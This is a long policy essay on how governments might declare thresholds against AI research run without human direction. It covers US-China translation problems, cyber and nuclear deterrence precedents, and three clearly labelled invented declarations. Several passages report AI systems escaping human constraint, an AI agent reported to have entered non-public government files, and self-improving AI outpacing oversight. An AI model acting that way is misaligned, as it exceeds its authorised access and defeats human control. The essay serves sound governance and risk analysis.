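In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a new name for AI. After the Washington summit, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), said only that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", and then called the technology "artificial intelligence".

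China's Foreign Ministry said it respected Trump's term, but China's account of the new dialogue kept the old name. The ministry's wording courteously avoided both accepting the term and rejecting it. An American reader could take the sentence for agreement, and the White House evidently did or chose to.

The new name creates a larger problem in Chinese because the obvious translation already has a meaning. *Trump Talks About AI* (2026), from the language-learning site Easy Mandarin News, translates Trump's term as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能). Chinese scholars use the same four characters for AI that surpasses people. *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (*Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*; 杨 [Yang], 2025) discusses a path from narrow AI through general intelligence to *chaoji zhineng*, which its English abstract translates as "superintelligence".

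English speakers now face the same confusion. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he did not mean Trump's word for AI. In written English, the space between "super" and "intelligence" is a small clue to which meaning is intended, but Chinese readers don't get this clue because Chinese has no spaces between words.

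Translation could also distort a Chinese message to Washington. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump rejected "anything to control or stifle SI" at the Shenzhen summit. If a Chinese diplomat then proposed limits on *chaoji zhineng*, meaning only systems far beyond human ability, an American interpreter might render this as a proposal to control "SI", which Trump had just refused.

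### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

The *Qiushi* article that mentions red lines and bottom lines drew foreign attention for a different sentence, about AI escaping human control. It appeared on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan (青原), with no post or institution given. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, the article calls it still more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations, and that this might even lead to serious risks to human survival.

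In the American debate, "intelligence explosion" usually means AI improving itself ever faster, which is close to the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. The Chinese term may be less definite. *Baofa* describes a volcano erupting or an epidemic breaking out, and writers who want the technical idea can also use *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), which contains the ordinary word for a bomb exploding. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers took the *baofa* phrase to mean an "intelligence burst", or rapid progress in general. The rest of the original sentence favours the technical meaning, since a boom in AI products would not obviously give a system its own goals.

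The sentence's authority is harder to judge. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that others may read it as the journal's own view. By Godwin and Miller's approach, the outlet ranks high, but the signature is obscure, and in the statements described here no senior official has repeated the sentence under his own name. The journal's website ran it again on 27 November in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests the editors stood by it, but a reprint by the same outlet adds no new authority.

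Parts of the idea are older. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects earlier statements. In one from 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button. MIRI campaigns for an international halt and picked statements it found encouraging, but the quotations show that loss of control was already an acceptable subject for Chinese diplomats. The explicit link between an intelligence explosion and human survival goes further than Zhang's statement.

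Other Chinese statements from the same months suggest no change of policy. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing rejected a slowdown. After the *Qiushi* article, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* mocked an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first at a forum in Hong Kong, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals.

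Gao's exception may be more useful to a foreign government than the *Qiushi* sentence, because it identifies a kind of AI that a Chinese adviser would restrict. The *Qiushi* article recommends starting with cooperation on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It also opposes countries that put their own security above others', which is how Beijing would probably describe an American threat of sabotage. A Washington official who quoted the line about human survival as evidence that China would welcome a red line would leave out most of the article.

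### One threshold, into Chinese and back

Suppose an American official drafts this warning:

> The United States will act to prevent China from developing superintelligence without human direction.

He intends it as deterrence, since no Chinese laboratory is known to have done this yet. A plausible Chinese version, written here as an illustration, would be:

> 美国将采取行动，阻止中国在没有人类指导的情况下发展超级智能。

A second translator, working only from the Chinese, could produce this:

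> The United States will take action to stop China from advancing super intelligence without human guidance.

Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but four terms have moved.

| Draft | Chinese | What may come back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevent | 阻止 (*zuzhi*) | stop | Could cover work already under way |
| developing | 发展 (*fazhan*) | advancing | Could cover the growth of a whole industry |
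| superintelligence | 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*) | "super intelligence" | Could cover all AI, as in Trump's usage |
| human direction | 人类指导 (*renlei zhidao*) | human guidance | A laboratory might comply by giving general instructions |

The first three changes broaden the warning. A Chinese official who expects containment could read it as compellence, a demand to halt existing AI work that Washington considers poorly supervised. The fourth weakens it, since *zhidao* can describe the advice a professor gives a student. China might therefore find the warning both more hostile and easier to satisfy than its author intended.

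Context would rule out some of these readings, and a good interpreter would ask about them. The drafter could also write a longer text that leaves less room:

> If Chinese AI systems begin to design and train their successors without people deciding the direction of the research, the United States will respond. This warning does not require China to stop any existing work.

In Chinese, *jinhou kaishi* (今后开始, "begin from now on") puts the forbidden act in the future, and naming the activity avoids the term *chaoji zhineng* (superintelligence). The last sentence clarifies the message, but including it is also a policy decision, because the text would then exempt a Chinese laboratory that had already secretly crossed the threshold. An official who refuses to include that sentence wants to keep the option of compellence, and a Chinese reader would be right to suspect this.

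### What bilingual glossaries can fix

To reduce misunderstandings between the two countries about nuclear weapons, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 terms in English and Chinese in 2008. It gives interpreters a common starting point, which is useful when two technical words look alike and a mistake could waste a day of talks.

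For disputed terms, a glossary needs a note on how each side uses them, with examples, as well as a matching translation. Even if an interpreter always translates "deterrence" as *weishe*, an American won't learn from the translation that a Chinese textbook includes compellence in the word. Experts also can't bind their governments. China signed the broad definition of strategic stability in 2016 despite the 2008 glossary.

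Governments have been more cautious than scientists. In 2015 the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a glossary of about 200 terms, after work led by China. Critics complained that it left out the hardest ones. The omission is understandable, since a government that officially defines "deterrence" may later have to justify its own conduct by that definition.

AI glossaries are at an earlier stage. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has been working on shared AI terms and published early results in 2024. Liu Chong's proposed common vocabulary would bring governments into such work. Even allies need shared terms, and the United States and the European Union issued a list of 65 AI terms in 2023 although their officials could already talk to each other in English.

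A nuclear glossary also stays current longer than an AI glossary. "Enriched uranium" meant much the same in 2026 as in 2008, while Washington changed its name for AI in a week. An AI glossary should therefore date its entries, and it would be more useful if it included cases alongside definitions. An entry on human direction could state whether each side counts an approval given by someone who hasn't read what they are approving. Where the two sides disagree, the entry can record both answers, so that neither government assumes the other applies the term the same way.

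### Whether words are the real problem

Many scholars of international relations would consider these differences in meaning secondary. Fearon argued in a 1995 article on the causes of war that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and good reasons to misrepresent it. Even an accurate translation can therefore leave a rival unsure whether a threat is a bluff. And if China believes that automated AI research would secure its future and the United States wants to prevent that research, they will be in conflict however their messages are translated.

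The Korean War and the dispute over chip controls support the view that deterrence messages fail more from disbelief than from mistranslation. In Korea, Washington understood Zhou Enlai's warning but did not believe him. Beijing has read American explanations of the chip controls carefully and rejected them. Both governments also employ excellent linguists and can ask for clarification, so they should usually catch an innocent mistranslation quickly.

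Governments sometimes want a message to read differently in each language. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, killing the Chinese pilot, and landed on Hainan island, where China held its 24 crew members. China demanded an apology and the United States refused, but the American ambassador eventually wrote that his country was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. Chinese officials translated this as *shenbiao qianyi* (深表歉意), which comes close to a formal apology, and released the crew. Each government told its public what the public wanted to hear, and an exact glossary would have made the settlement harder.

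That worked because both governments wanted the same outcome and had to agree on it only once. A threshold, however, has to guide a rival's laboratories for years. If Washington and Beijing understand the threshold differently, they may not find out until an American agency decides that a Chinese laboratory has crossed it.

Wording matters most when the two countries' interests are compatible enough for a bargain. China would ignore even a perfectly translated warning if it were determined to automate its AI research. If it were willing to keep people in charge, as Gao's remarks suggest some of its advisers would be, it might comply with a narrow threshold but resist the same threshold if it were phrased as a demand to stop advancing AI. In that case, the choice between *zuzhi* and *jinhou kaishi* would affect what China thought the United States wanted, and therefore whether it saw any point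 in complying.

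## What a first governmental declaration could look like

Before AI, governments had to decide what to say about cyberattacks, and they faced some of the same difficulties. Private companies owned most of the targets, attackers could hide, and the word "cyberattack" covered everything from defacing a website to disabling a power grid.

### How cyber deterrence became official policy

In its International Strategy for Cyberspace of May 2011, the Obama administration promised to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace "as we would to any other threat to our country". It reserved the right to use military force but said it would try other options first where it could. It did not define a hostile act or say what evidence it would need, and it gave no assurance to a state that refrained from such acts.

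The United States responded much more mildly than the strategy's wording allowed. After an attack wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea. Obama called the attack "cybervandalism" and imposed sanctions. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. It announced no punishment. A rival could work out from these cases, but not from the strategy, that theft and vandalism would not bring a military response.

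At their Wales summit in September 2014, NATO's leaders agreed that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, the treaty clause under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and that they would decide case by case. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through companies in several member countries and did about $10 billion of damage. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but no ally invoked Article 5. Albania considered invoking it after a 2022 attack that it blamed on Iran, but broke off diplomatic relations instead. In 2021 the allies had added that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. That is a sensible answer to salami tactics, but it leaves the threshold as vague as before.

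The understanding that Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015 was much narrower. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The understanding did not cover ordinary espionage, including the theft of personnel records. The two governments signed no treaty, but China faced a specific threat, since American officials had let it be known that summer that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

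The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply. However, the fall began in mid-2014, before the understanding, so the understanding cannot have caused all of it, and a reorganisation of the Chinese army may have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and prosecutors had charged two men with stealing from companies for its Ministry of State Security. The most precise of the three texts came with the clearest change in behaviour, but the change did not last.

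The 2015 wording also had a weakness that an AI declaration could easily repeat. It depended on the purpose of the theft. Investigators who can prove that somebody copied a turbine design may be unable to prove who was meant to profit.

### Britain's "line in the sand"

The nearest thing to a governmental AI threshold so far came on 30 November 2026, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His principle was that people must always keep control of AI systems, and he said the dangerous tipping point was AI that improves itself without human direction.

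Burnham was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The institute was "highly uncertain" but thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

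Burnham's statement had three of the six parts of a complete declaration: a speaker with authority, an activity and an addressee, which was every nation. He did not say what would count as proof that somebody had crossed the line or how Britain would respond, and because he made no threat, he had none to limit with an assurance. He was calling for a rule, and a company or government that ignored him would risk only disapproval. The statement matters because a head of government has now publicly named research without human direction as the thing to prevent, and a state that wanted to add a threat could borrow that definition.

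### Choosing a form

A leader's speech is the quickest way to declare a threshold. In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter used his State of the Union address to warn that the United States would repel any outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf, by force if necessary. He clearly had the authority to speak for the country, although the armed forces then had to create a unit able to carry out the promise. A speech also has to be clear to a television audience, so it suits activities that can be described in a sentence, and automated AI research may not be one of them.

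Declaring a threshold in a national strategy gives officials time to argue over definitions and shows the rival that several departments agree. But such documents appear every few years and cover many subjects, so a rival could miss a sentence on AI or dismiss it as padding. The task force under Jay Clayton that Wasinger and Yang describe might produce something sooner. If its 120-day term began when Trump named Clayton in early October 2026, it should report around the start of February 2027. The idea that it would recommend a threshold for Chinese research is conjecture.

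A law is the hardest form of declaration to withdraw. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which sets a red line in statute, says that the state "shall" use non-peaceful means if Taiwan secedes, if major incidents amounting to secession occur, or if the chances of peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". The commitment is firm, but the third trigger is almost entirely a matter of judgement, so writing a threshold into law does not guarantee that it is precise. A statute on AI would also take longer to amend than other forms of declaration when research methods changed.

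At the G20 summit in Hangzhou in September 2016, Obama privately told Vladimir Putin to "cut it out" and threatened serious consequences if Russia kept interfering in the American election. In December he described the conversation to reporters and said he had seen no further tampering with the election process. However, emails that Russian hackers had stolen earlier had kept appearing throughout October. Making the warning public let Obama show that he had given one, but it also invited the question of why he had waited until after the vote to punish Russia.

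Governments can issue a joint statement without ratifying anything. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the American government on AI risk, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to approve it. But a joint statement may not commit anyone to much. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin released in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

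A group of smaller states could also declare a threshold and back it by threatening to withhold things that AI companies need, since they could not plausibly threaten to bomb a data centre. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory that AI chips use. If these countries announced that they would stop supplying any project that let AI run its own research, the threat would be legal, visible and reversible. It would also expose them to retaliation from two much larger powers, and it could fail if even one government kept selling. Without such a threat, their declaration would resemble the American moratorium on anti-satellite tests, which attracted many supporters but not Russia or China.

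### Choosing a venue

The first opportunity is days away, when the G20 leaders meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump and Xi are likely to hold their fourth meeting of the year there (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The summit is an unpromising place for a text on AI. Washington has narrowed the agenda to economic priorities and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) cites sources who, as early as July, described the event as a setting for the two presidents to meet. A private warning in a side room, as in Hangzhou, would fit better than a communiqué.

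Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Burnham admits that the world cannot wait that long, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20's Miami summit. In November 2015, two months after the Obama–Xi understanding, G20 leaders adopted nearly the same promise on commercial hacking. But Washington and Beijing had already reached their own agreement by then, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judges that Britain needs both of them on board now. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)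 contrasts with Burnham's position.

The US–China dialogue has fewer participants and a more closely related subject. Before Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials who already discuss human judgement could also discuss what it means in a laboratory. But the dialogue is still limited. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

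In January 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. According to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), three of the five repeated the sentence in Shenzhen, in a text that otherwise covered fuel, UN reform and immunity from international courts. A principle that all five can sign probably doesn't require any of them to change what they do.

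The UN General Assembly holds an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, the second day of the Miami summit, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance follows in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). The UN process is open to everybody and would suit smaller states that wanted support for a rule. But the resolution that created the dialogue limits it to non-military AI, so a threat of sabotage would be out of place there.

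NATO could adapt the formula on cyber attacks in its 2014 Wales Summit Declaration and announce that an attack by an AI system may trigger Article 5. A threshold for AI research would suit NATO less well, because all 32 members would have to agree to it, including the United States, whose companies are closest to crossing it.

| Venue | Scheduled or reported | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| G20, Miami | 14–15 December 2026; economic agenda; Trump–Xi meeting likely | That the two would discuss a threshold |
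| G20, Manchester | 27–28 November 2027; Britain seeks an AI compact | That Washington and Beijing would accept it |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange of testing methods; an alert channel | That it would define human direction |
| Five permanent members | No AI meeting known | That they would extend their nuclear statement to AI |
| UN | Meeting on 15 December 2026; dialogue in May 2027 | That smaller states would use it to declare a threshold |
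| NATO | Albania named in 2025 as host of the summit after July 2026 | That allies would apply the cyber formula to AI |

### Who has most reason to speak first

No government has reported plans to declare a threshold, so what follows is inference from their interests.

The country that leads in AI has only a weak motive to declare a threshold first, because its own laboratories would probably be the first to cross it. It might still do so if it feared that a rival would steal its models and use them more recklessly, or if it had already decided to restrain its own companies and wanted other countries to restrain theirs. The current American government shows no sign of either. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*.

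A close follower such as China has more to gain than the leader from declaring a threshold. It would be shut out if the leader's AI systems began improving themselves, and the threshold would constrain it little for now, since the leader would reach it first. But by making the threat, China would admit that it is behind and invite the leader to hold it to the same rule if it catches up. It could limit the first problem by describing its warning as a defence of everybody's interests, and the second by giving the declaration an expiry date. Another obstacle is that China has rejected calls to slow down.

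A state with little AI but strong means of disruption has the least to lose from declaring a threshold. Russia has experienced hackers and no leading laboratory to restrain, and its nuclear weapons would make others cautious about retaliating. But it would have trouble making the threat useful because it cannot offer to hold back its own research in return. Washington and Beijing might both regard the declaration as blackmail and improve their defences. The NotPetya cyberattack also suggests that the Russian government is comfortable acting without an announcement and denying it afterwards.

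On balance, the close follower has the best reason to speak first, but Britain, which belongs to none of these groups, has gone furthest toward a declaration. It has a respected testing institute and a G20 presidency that needs an agenda. It also risked little by speaking because it threatened nobody.

### An invented American statement, deliberately vague

The three declarations that follow are invented. No government has issued or proposed them. This one imitates the current administration's vocabulary:

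> The United States leads the world in Super Intelligence, and we will keep that lead. We will not allow any foreign power to endanger the American people with runaway Super Intelligence. Any nation that tries will face consequences of our choosing.

If the president delivers the declaration, it is clear who is speaking. The prohibited activity is unclear, because "runaway" could describe a system that has escaped its makers or a project that is merely moving very fast. The declaration contains no standard of evidence or assurance. It also doesn't specify the response, as in 2011, and a rival that remembered the sanctions after the Sony attack might expect sanctions again.

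Beijing would probably pay most attention to the first sentence. Like Sullivan's remarks on keeping a lead in chips, it leaves China no safe level of progress, so the warning that follows would look like more containment. "Any foreign power" also includes Britain, where Google DeepMind does much of its research. Under the government's legal definition of "Super Intelligence", the threat could apply to a Chinese delivery app that behaved oddly.

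The statement names only foreigners, so it binds American companies less than a general rule would. Other governments could still apply the word "runaway" to American AI. Biometric Update reports that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics site. Australia could ask whether the same reasoning entitled it to choose some of the consequences.

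Removing the first sentence would help more than any other change. The drafter could also make the response less alarming by beginning with a milder step. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) argues that governments should set thresholds in advance at which cloud and AI companies may take narrow, reversible steps against an agent on their own systems, such as suspending it. Public authorities would have to decide on anything beyond that. The paper is about AI-driven cyberattacks, but a deterrent threat could also escalate in stages, with the state first demanding an explanation and resorting to sabotage only if the rival refuses.

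### An invented Chinese statement against technological hegemony

> China firmly opposes any country using artificial intelligence to seek technological hegemony. If a certain country hands AI research over to machines in order to monopolise the technology, it will gravely endanger the security of all humanity. China will not sit idly by, and will take all necessary measures to safeguard its security and development interests.

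This text is more specific than the American one because it names an activity, handing AI research over to machines. But it applies only if the purpose is monopoly, and purpose was the weak point of the 2015 understanding on hacking. An American company could reply that it wanted to cure diseases. A Chinese laboratory that published its model weights could claim to be sharing the technology, so the condition in effect exempts China's open models. The statement includes no standard of evidence and no assurance.

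Washington's most likely mistake would be to ignore the declaration. Chinese officials complain about American hegemony so often that a reader might skim past the new clause about machines, or assume it was about chip controls. "Will not sit idly by" is one of Beijing's recognised warning formulas, but an American official who didn't know this could take it for ordinary indignation, especially if it came from a spokesman rather than in a formal government statement.

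The declaration would appeal to countries that resent American control of advanced chips. But foreigners could also use its wording against China. The next time a Chinese company boasted of a "self-training" model, journalists would ask the Foreign Ministry whether research had been handed over to machines.

China could add an assurance in its usual vocabulary. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for early consultations on sensitive issues to reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. China could offer such consultations before taking any "necessary measures" and state that it does not object to research directed by people. Washington would then know what it had to do to avoid those measures.

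### An invented joint statement on research without human direction

> The United States and China affirm that people must direct the research that produces more capable AI, and must be able to stop it. Neither country will permit such research on its territory without human direction. Each will promptly inform the other if it learns that this has occurred. Neither will attack the other's AI facilities while both keep these commitments.

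This is the most complete of the three. In it, two countries address each other, specify an activity and give an assurance. It only implies the threat. If neither country will attack while the commitments are kept, each may consider itself free to attack once they are broken, and the text does not specify who decides whether they have been broken. Hawks in both the United States and China could cite the last sentence as permission to attack.

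The wording "on its territory" would let a company move the forbidden work to a data centre in Malaysia. The duty to inform would require a government to report its own violation to the state most likely to punish it. The statement also has no standard of evidence, and Jackson (2026), in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, is still asking how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

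*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why older agreements were easier to verify. Under a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. There is no test for AI that all experts would accept.

The statement would bind the United States most, at least at first, and Washington would probably need a law to make American companies comply. Trump would also be accepting the kind of limit he has repeatedly dismissed. The Harris brothers expect him to deal directly with Xi only after an AI disaster that kills people. That is a guess, but it fits his public position.

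A more modest version would leave out the last sentence, say only that recursive self-improvement "without human direction" should not happen, and make no promise about any state's territory. More governments could sign it, but it would not deter anyone. It would be close to Burnham's principle, or to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), in which civil society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

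| Part | American sample | Chinese sample | Joint sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | President | Depends on who delivers it | Both governments |
| Activity | "Runaway" AI | Machine-run research, if the aim is monopoly | Research without human direction |
| Evidence | None | None | None |
| Response | Open | "All necessary measures" | Implied by the last sentence |
| Assurance | None | None | No attack while both comply |
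| Addressee | Every foreign power | "A certain country" | Each other |

### Restraint without threats

Another way to repair the joint statement is to delete the condition from its last sentence, so that it reads, "Neither will attack the other's AI facilities." This is close to what Mazarr recommends as an alternative to MAIM. He wants the United States to adopt the pledge as formal doctrine and support it with transparency, visible restraint in using new AI capabilities against others, and joint work on dangers both countries fear, such as AI-designed pathogens.

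Mazarr adds three measures that do not depend on China's goodwill. The United States would watch foreign AI programmes closely, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make itself hard to hurt. His strategy centres on the third measure, which includes dispersing and defending AI infrastructure and protecting power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks by anyone.

He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side knew it could still retaliate after being hit, so neither gained much by striking first. MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

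Mazarr's case rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment will leave a rival helpless. If he is right, states have little reason to attack preventively, and declaring a threshold would serve little purpose. He concedes that one sharp threshold in AI progress would change this. The AI Security Institute's letter makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was when he wrote in early 2026, although the institute itself is unsure.

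The pledge would also be hard to verify. Everybody would notice a missile strike on a data centre, but a corrupted training run might look like a software fault, so neither side could be certain that the other was keeping its word. A promise not to interfere would also protect reckless projects as well as careful ones. Under Mazarr's plan, if a laboratory were losing control of its AI, its neighbours would have to rely on warnings, persuasion and their own defences.

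Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for agreed limits on AI and suggest confidence-building measures as an intermediate course. Governments could begin these while they argued about thresholds, and the information they exchanged would make a later declaration easier to write.

### Whether a declaration would speed up or hide the work

Any of these texts that carried a threat might encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Mazarr and his colleagues observe that a country able to reach superintelligence before its rival strikes could then block the strike. Such a country has a reason to hurry as soon as it is warned. A ChatGPT summary of Mazarr's position, which he requested and approved, lists secrecy and arms racing among the likely effects of threats.

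Declaring a threshold could defeat a threat that would otherwise have worked. Suppose a laboratory needs eight months, after it automates its research, to build a system that can protect it from sabotage. Its rival needs three months to notice the automation and two more to act, which leaves three months to spare. Now suppose the rival declares its threshold, and the laboratory responds by working faster and hiding its work. The laboratory then needs only six months, and the rival takes five to notice. Because the rival still needs two months to act, it is a month too late.

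A company could hide automated research simply by saying less about it, since outsiders already struggle to see such work. The AI Security Institute warned in its letter, according to the Russian business site Inc., that AI companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments risk learning about real capabilities late.

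But concealment does slow a project down. If splitting the work among small, disguised sites stretched the six months to nine, the rival in the example would again have time to act. Governments can also race and hide without hearing a threat, because they fear losing and want to protect their secrets. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that "certain things don't have to be said" when discussing whether to threaten to bomb data centres that go rogue. If the American and Chinese governments each already assume that the other might sabotage them, a declaration adds little fear and is useful because it specifies what they may safely do.

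The danger of racing and concealment is therefore greatest with texts like the first two samples, which threaten without offering any assurance, because a laboratory that cannot tell which research would trigger a response has nothing to gain by slowing down. The danger is smaller with a private text that permits human-directed research, gives the rival time to explain itself and starts with a mild response. Even then, a government should expect the rival to learn from its questions what to hide, and should work out how to detect a hidden project before announcing that it will act against one.
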